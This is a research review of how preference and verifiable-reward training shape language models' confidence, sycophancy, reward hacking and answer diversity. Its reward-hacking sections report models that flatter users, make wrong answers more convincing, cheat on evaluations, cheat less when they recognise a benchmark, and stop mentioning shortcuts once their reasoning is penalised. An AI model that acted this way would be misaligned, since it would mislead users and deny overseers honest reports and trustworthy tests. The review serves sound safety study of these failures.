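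The human judgments used to train that reward model show a much weaker bias against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters disliked hedging more than they liked confident phrasing. The comparison with the reward model is rough because these datasets cover many tasks besides trivia, but it suggests that the reward model amplified the raters' preference. This bias against hedged wording is separate from reward models' bias towards high numerical confidence.

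Zhou and colleagues found a matching change in three GPT-3 models. When asked to express their certainty, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions used more hedges than confident phrases, while the RLHF version did the reverse.

The loss of hedges matters because people read a plain answer as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening of an AI's answer to a hard question about a capital city and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

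Preference training can also teach models to abstain. In Tülu 3, DPO raised abstention by 10 points at both model sizes. Models learn this behaviour directly from pairs in which the preferred response declines to answer or corrects a false premise. Raters probably penalise a hedge on a trivia question because it makes the answer seem less useful, but when a question has a false premise, they can see that a direct answer is wrong.

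Training a model to abstain on some kinds of question may not teach it to abstain on kinds missing from the training data. On questions with missing context, the smaller Tülu 3 model abstained less after post-training than its base model did, and most of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such questions.

### Safety refusals are a separate behaviour

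Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. A model may well know how to build a bomb when it refuses to explain it, but it lacks the information it needs to calculate the dog's dose. *AbstentionBench* therefore excludes refusals based on safety, copyright or company policy.

The two behaviours can change independently. In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o3 and the older o1 both gave safe responses 92% of the time. Their results on factual questions differed much more, especially on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

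| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, hallucinated | PersonQA, correct | PersonQA, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

If these are shares of all questions, as the totals suggest, o1 left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. By answering more often, o3 raised its share of correct answers by 12 points and its share of wrong answers by 17. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and said that finding the cause would take more research. Both models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so comparing them does not show how RLVR changes a model that has not had it.

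### Hallucination in current models

Frontier models now differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of difficult factual questions, calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

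In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly and had a hallucination rate close to 70%.

Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59 when there is no penalty, but Gemini leads by about 45 to 2 when each wrong answer loses 3 points. Both models went through many kinds of training, so the scores cannot show which reward made one of them more willing to guess.

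A newer model sometimes abstains less than its predecessor. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, much as o3 had compared with o1 on PersonQA, and its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's.

Net scores have nevertheless risen sharply since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, when the best models scored only slightly above 0. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which makes it harder for most models, so easier questions do not explain the improvement.

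Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in early November, at 4%. A low rate alone is weak evidence of what a model knows, since a model that always abstained would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%.

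## How models exploit each kind of reward

Models can earn reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which researchers call reward hacking. A model trained with RLHF can please or persuade a judge without helping anyone, while one trained with RLVR can pass the check without doing the task. There is good evidence of both failures, but it is harder to trace each one to a single kind of training.

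### Agreement that earns approval

Sycophancy is seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, usually by agreeing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. The assistants were more positive about a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

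To test whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user, researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels with 71% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

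Even a preference that small can have a large effect after training, as with the raters who were split 60% to 40%. If half of a model's answers agree with the user and raters prefer agreement by 56% to 44%, 92% of answers agree at the optimum when β is 0.1. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) worked out the general condition, which Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) summarise in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. What matters is whether the starting model's agreeing answers get a higher average reward than its other answers. If p is the share that agree, a weak push from the reward changes that share by about

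p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of the others) / β

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who were judging replies to someone else's misconception, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

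Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback became more biased towards the user's tastes, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But some forms of sycophancy decreased when the team instead sampled up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The study is therefore strong evidence that raters reward agreement, but weaker evidence that RLHF is the main cause of sycophancy.

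### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined many rewards, covering whether answers were correct, helpful and safe and whether users liked them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

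The tests before release did not prevent the mistake. The usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because a model that has learned to please people will do well in it. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

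### Where sycophancy enters

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five families and at stages from base model to final release. They used multiple-choice questions that each model got right on its own, and either put a wrong suggestion in the prompt or objected after the model had answered.

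One measure of how firmly a model holds an answer is its lead, the natural logarithm of the answer's probability minus the natural logarithm of the suggested alternative's probability. A suggestion reduces the lead, and the model switches to the alternative only if the reduction is larger than the lead. For example, a model that assigns two options 95% and 5% has a lead of 2.9. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 lowers the probability of the original answer to 72%, so the model keeps it. The same suggestion would change the answer of a model that started at 80% and 20%, because its lead was only 1.4.

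Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger. As a result, when the prompt contained the suggestion, the firmer released models changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though the suggestion moved their probabilities at least as much on this scale. A low rate of changed answers can therefore be a side effect of the same sharpening that makes models overconfident.

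Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But giving in to an objection mostly appeared after post-training. When the user only expressed doubt, the base models rarely gave up more than 20% of their correct answers. The post-trained models gave up more than half of the answers they had low confidence in and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. When the user named a wrong alternative after the model had answered, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence was in the original prompt.

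Preference training was not always responsible. Tülu 3 models gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage, including the final RLVR stage. The stages differ in both data and method, and Yao and colleagues do not identify which matters. Their test covers only one-letter answers without reasoning. Other studies define sycophancy differently. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) count five main ways of measuring it and note that researchers have not tested whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

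### More convincing without being more correct

A judge with no opinion of their own can still be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and asked people to judge their answers. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

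For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgments of arguments about passages like those in the task. The programming reward was a simple stand-in for human judgment.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
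| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in accepted answers is not due to a change in which questions it could answer. With the task-specific reward, people misjudged more than half of the answers.

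Carelessness does not explain the results, since the readers used their full three minutes for both versions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and the evidence the model made up was more believable. Wen and colleagues also tested a probe of the model's internal state that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

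### Passing a check without doing the task

Flattery has no effect on a program that runs tests, but the program can reward only what its designers thought to test. Under a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy produces passing attempts in the same relative proportions as the model did before training, including any that pass by taking shortcuts.

Suppose a model completes a task properly in 20% of attempts, takes a shortcut that passes the check in 5%, and fails in the rest. At the optimum, 80% of its attempts are proper solutions and 20% are shortcuts. If it starts with a harder task that it completes properly in only 1% of attempts, and still takes the shortcut in 5%, shortcuts grow to 83% of attempts. Shortcuts can therefore become common even when the check rewards them no more than proper solutions, and the problem is worst on tasks the model can rarely complete properly.

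Finished models take shortcuts on checked tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have a skill when it has only exploited the test. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

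Some models cheat more often than others. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are much less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gives early results from an unfinished cheating benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. The real difference may be smaller, because Fable 5.2 still seemed to exploit weaknesses in graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

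The rates also depend on the test. In one task designed to tempt models to take a shortcut, peralice found that Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included an extra line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on one task, but it suggests that a low rate in a test the model can recognise may not carry over to ordinary use.

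### Penalising what the model writes

Reasoning models often mention a shortcut in their chain of thought before taking it. A developer could therefore try to prevent shortcuts by penalising reasoning that mentions them. Google estimated the effect of this kind of pressure by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the frequency of words related to reward hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for example from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

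In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking. This is also expected, since a penalty on the written reasoning lowers the reward for a shortcut the model discusses openly but not for one it doesn't mention.

### Does each reward have its own failure?

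Wen and colleagues call their programming experiment RLHF, but its reward was an automatic check. They had too little human data to train a reward model, so they gave each program a reward of 1 if it passed two simple tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this reward because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators themselves. Training on this reward still made wrong programs more convincing to people, so a model can learn to mislead human judges without a reward model.

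Wen and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of reward. They trained the same starting models again, rewarding only correct answers in the reading task and only programs that passed every available test in the programming task. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. In the reading task, people were often unsure because the reward did nothing to improve the model's arguments. In the programming task, people's confidence became better calibrated.

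The reading task compares a preference reward with a correctness reward on models that share a starting point, so it is good evidence that the preference reward made the model more persuasive. The programming task instead compares a narrow check with a thorough one. Both comparisons used 7-billion-parameter models and a subset of 160 questions, and neither measured sycophancy. No one appears to have trained one copy of a model with RLHF and another with RLVR, then compared how often each takes shortcuts on agent tasks.

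Some experiments show that training on checked tasks can teach reward hacking. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes one in which Anthropic gave a model documents about reward hacking and then trained it on real coding tasks. The model learned to hack the reward and also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Varied RLHF safety training was one of three remedies that worked. When AISI repeated the experiment with open models, reward hacking appeared consistently but the wider misbehaviour did not. Because Anthropic gave its model the documents beforehand, its experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary RLVR.

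The cheating rate of a released model is even harder to interpret, because released models have usually been through both kinds of reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, seem to account for most of the safety-related behaviour tested in Gemini, including reward hacking. The researchers do not extend this finding to other model families.

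Misleading people and exploiting checks may also be related. According to *Why do models task game*, models that cheat more on agent tasks also tend to make up plausible answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as how to use software that does not exist. This could reflect a general tendency to bluff, or differences in what developers prioritise.

Many tasks now use a reward that falls between the two kinds. For a medical question, a developer might write a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as naming the likely cause and explaining when to see a doctor. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. The explicit criteria resemble an RLVR check, but a persuasive answer can mislead the judge much as it can mislead a human rater. The rubric can also be incomplete. If it has no criterion about drug safety, an answer can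 recommend a dangerous combination of drugs and still get full marks.

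## How varied a model's answers remain

In theory, RLHF and RLVR both concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, so its repeated attempts at a prompt should become more alike. Trained models do give less varied answers than their base models. But in two families of open models whose developers released every stage, most of the variety disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, before training on either kind of reward began.

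Variety matters to a writer who wants several ideas for a story, and to a developer who samples many solutions to a hard problem and keeps the best one.

### What counts as variety

To measure how varied a model's answers are, researchers usually sample several answers to one prompt and compare them. Lexical variety is the range of words and phrases in the answers. Semantic variety is how much the answers differ in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the average distance between pairs of vectors. A third measure counts distinct solutions, such as different final answers or methods of proof.

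These measures can disagree. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees whether pairs of correct mathematical solutions used the same approach. Standard lexical and semantic measures sometimes scored two versions of one method as further apart than two different methods. Small changes in wording or notation, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to cause these errors.

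Variety differs from calibration, since a model that always gives the same answer may be right or wrong. It also differs from representing people's views, since a model could write ten very different essays about a tax that all support it.

### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. For Think, they compared only the final answers, without the chain of thought. The table gives semantic variety as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

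| Route | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think's large loss of variety came from imitating about 2.3 million examples written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's examples came from more sources. Its figure of −38 is a net change, because its fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62%. Variety fell to 38% of its original level and then rose to 62%, so the second dataset restored about 40% of what the first had removed. DPO then reduced variety more in Instruct, which had more of it left.

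These results suggest that training data can matter more than the type of reward. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the variety of the model's answers with one dataset and increased it with another. The same RLVR method slightly increased variety on one training route and reduced it on the other. But the two datasets differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that the number of teachers caused the difference.

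*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) tests that explanation more directly. Before reinforcement learning, versions of Qwen3-1.7B learned to imitate the same number of solutions, from either twelve models or one. After reinforcement learning on puzzles, the version trained on solutions from twelve models solved more problems within 64 attempts. Choosing solutions that took different approaches helped even when they all came from one model.

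On a story-writing task, the finished Olmo 3 Think model told more similar stories in more varied language. Its lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so measuring word choice alone would have missed the loss.

### Contested questions and stories

Think lost the most semantic variety on PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, and on TruthfulQA, with drops of 78% and 79%. On a separate measure of whether answers contradict or imply one another, Think's answers to PRISM prompts still contradicted each other more often than not, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence, and their measures do not show which viewpoints disappeared.

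On the story-writing task, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. However, a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. None of RL-Zero's rewards covered story-writing, so RLVR probably left its story-writing ability mostly unchanged.

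### Does long reasoning cause the loss?

Think writes a chain of thought before each answer, which might steer the model towards one conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave it an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Variety did not recover at any training stage, apart from small increases on stories and on one set of instructions. The test is somewhat artificial because the models had not learned to answer this way, but it is good evidence that the narrowing lies in the model's weights, where a user cannot undo it by switching the reasoning off.

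### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives?

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making many different mistakes, so some loss of variety is welcome. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety both among all answers and among only the correct ones. If overall variety falls by 0.20 and variety among correct answers falls by 0.12, then 60% of the loss is reduced variety among correct answers and the rest comes from removing errors.

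Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss of variety on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on HumanEval. The low figures for code may understate the narrowing, since Think's correct programs were still more alike than the base model's on a measure of program structure.

Narrowing a model's answers limits what it gains from repeated sampling. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's. Think was still far more accurate on a single attempt, at 93% compared with 56%. The effect is clearer between models of similar accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, Think without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common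 answer added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for Think.

### Evidence that RLVR narrows what a model can solve

The RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, close to the base model's 56%, so training had barely improved their accuracy on this task. RL-Zero's 93% therefore does not show that RLVR is harmless to the variety of answers. Narrowing was clearer in experiments where RLVR improved accuracy more.

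Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

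For mathematics, one study compared base models with the same models after RLVR alone. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, it reached the correct answer through valid reasoning at least once on 24. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to restore its randomness helped only slightly.

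The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This is compatible with the Olmo 3 results, where imitation removed the most variety, because imitation can teach a model to solve more problems while making its answers to each one more alike.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@k does not prove this, because losses on some problems may outweigh gains on others. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight attempts per problem. A problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, so further training on it can barely raise that score but can still make the model's answers less varied. Between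 the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average accuracy on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. The gains are only moderate evidence of new ability. A model with a 1-in-500 chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so training may have made some rare solutions more common.

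Training only on problems with no successes in the eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. These updates could only make the sampled wrong attempts less likely, which left more probability for other attempts. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from groups with no successes, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also notes. Chen and colleagues developed this approach into a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. On Minerva, the method raised accuracy from 24.4% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at 81.1%, compared with 80.9% for the base model.

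### How the narrowing spreads

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the different final answers that Llama and Qwen models gave to each question during RLVR, and compared them with the same number of samples from the starting model. The models in training gave fewer different answers even to questions they had never solved, although the correctness reward provided no training signal on those questions. Training on solved questions probably reduces variety on unsolved ones because the model uses the same weights for both.

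One proposed remedy adds a bonus for final answers that have rarely appeared before. On its own, the bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. Versions that also penalised common answers improved both accuracy and pass@k.

The narrowing is still strongest on the training questions. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR and grouped its solutions by their symbolic steps. The solutions fell into no more than two groups for 45% of training questions but only 22% of unfamiliar ones. The difference is reliable enough to help detect which questions a developer used for training.

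RLVR also reduces the number of approaches a model uses. Lee and colleagues had a language model group correct solutions by approach, and its judgments agreed with human judgments 85% of the time. After GRPO, the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 1.96 to 1.76 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Yet both models solved more competition problems within 32 attempts than before GRPO.

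Rewarding variety directly did not solve this. Bonuses for different wording or equations mostly produced new versions of the same methods. When Lee and colleagues instead rewarded the smaller model for approaches that a judge model classed as different, an independent judge counted only 1.4 to 1.5 approaches, fewer than after ordinary GRPO. The model had learned to exploit the first judge's scoring.

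### Variety after preference training

The early evidence on RLHF comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared a supervised fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model before and after RLHF with PPO, using 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. RLHF greatly reduced the lexical and semantic variety among summaries of the same post, but hardly changed their logical variety. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The RLHF model wrote better summaries, even of news articles, which were unlike its training data.

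Increasing the KL penalty reduced both quality and variety. Yue and colleagues found a similar result with RLVR, where a small KL penalty left accuracy about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. In the exact solution, a stronger penalty preserves more of the reference model's spread, but these experiments show that real training may not follow that solution. A novelty bonus looks more promising. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it raised the variety of summaries by 17% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 6% for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with standard RLHF.

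Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. To score the diversity of its responses to a prompt, they showed several to a separate base model and measured how hard the next one was to predict, with a deduction for incoherent text. On general instructions, the score fell from 0.481 for the OLMo 2 base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the drop, DPO for about a fifth and RLVR for very little. The paper's text and table are inconsistent on whether the DPO step was statistically significant for these prompts, but it was clearly significant for a second set.

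### Why RLVR alone and RLVR last give different results

A final RLVR stage may change variety very little because earlier stages have already removed most of it. Before RLVR, Olmo 3 Instruct had only 39% of the base model's variety. It then lost 5 points during RLVR, about an eighth of what remained, which is a larger proportion than RL-Zero's 7%. Think had 34% before RLVR, and its variety rose slightly. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that RLVR without a KL penalty let Think recover some answers that earlier training had suppressed, but they did not test this.

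Averages over many tasks also understate the loss of variety on the tasks where the reward applies. On GSM8K, Instruct's RLVR stage removed 37% of the base model's variety, compared with 5% across all the tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also worsen the later narrowing. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) measures entropy, or how unpredictable a model's next token is. Extending supervised fine-tuning from 1 to 5.8 passes through the data lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120, and entropy then collapsed further during GRPO. Nearly identical attempts tend to earn equal rewards, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. *E3-TIR* (2026) likewise reports that models trained to reason with tools ended up with fewer kinds of solution when supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning.

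The settings of the RLVR run also affect entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell faster when they made more updates on each batch of attempts or used less varied training problems. GRPO's clipping rule normally limits the increase in a token's probability to about 20% per batch. Raising this limit to 28% prevented entropy from collapsing, because rare tokens in successful attempts could gain more probability. A bonus that kept entropy near its starting level also led to higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME than ordinary GRPO, so accuracy can improve without a collapse in entropy.

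In the same experiments, the model assigned higher probabilities to both its correct and its incorrect responses after GRPO, and the gap between them shrank. Lowering entropy made this overconfidence worse, and a bonus for higher entropy reduced it.

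## Predicting when people disagree

Calibration concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. In disagreement modelling, developers use language models to predict how people's answers will differ, for example what share of readers would call a post hate speech. This matters because companies increasingly use models in place of human annotators, and a model that can predict which posts people would dispute can pass those posts to a person.

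Annotators often disagree for reasons beyond carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words as evidence. They probably noticed the same things but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

### Calibrated about the majority, blind to the minority

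If 60% of people call a post hateful, researchers usually count the majority's label as the correct one. A model that gives this label with 100% confidence is then right and has zero calibration error, even though its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who disagree. A model that reports 60% matches the split in people's views exactly, but on a set of such posts it would look underconfident by 40 percentage points.

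*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading when people disagree. It uses ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hypothetical classifier that knows the exact split of votes always picks the majority label, but its average confidence is 75%, so its ECE is 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, was fairly inaccurate but had a better ECE of 0.14.

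Baan and colleagues propose instead comparing the model's predicted distribution with the distribution of human votes on each item. One of their measures compares the entropy of the two, which shows whether the model's probabilities are as spread out as the annotators' votes. Another checks whether both distributions rank the labels in the same order. The strictest is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but lowered its average total variation distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

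We therefore can't infer which kind of model is better at predicting disagreement from Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models often state their confidence more accurately than chat models.

### A direct comparison

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, made the most direct comparison of RLHF and RLVR models on this task. They used five datasets:

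- the Gab Hate Corpus, in which annotators marked posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not
- HelpSteer2, in which they chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses
- three versions of GoEmotions, in which they marked whether a post expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion

Every item had at least four annotators. For each dataset, the team drew 1,000 items at random and collected 200 divided items, on which the minority included at least two people and made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

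If p is the share of annotators who gave the positive label and p̂ is the model's prediction, the variance of the human labels is p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when people split evenly, and zero when they all agree. The study uses two main measures:

variance correlation = correlation between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂) across items

average distance = average of |p − p̂|

Variance correlation measures whether the model predicts disagreement on the right items, and higher is better. It does not measure which side is larger, since shares of 20% and 80% both have a variance of 0.16. It also does not measure the overall level of disagreement, so a model that always predicts half the true variance gets a perfect correlation. Both kinds of error increase the average distance, so a lower distance is better. With two labels, the average distance equals the total variation distance.

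The models came in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The RLHF group consisted of chat models, which either answered directly or wrote a short chain of thought first. The RLVR group consisted of DeepSeek-R1 and four models distilled from it. The prompts included the guidelines written for the human annotators and an instruction to consider why people might disagree. Half of the tests also included five labelled examples.

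### Asking for the split or sampling answers

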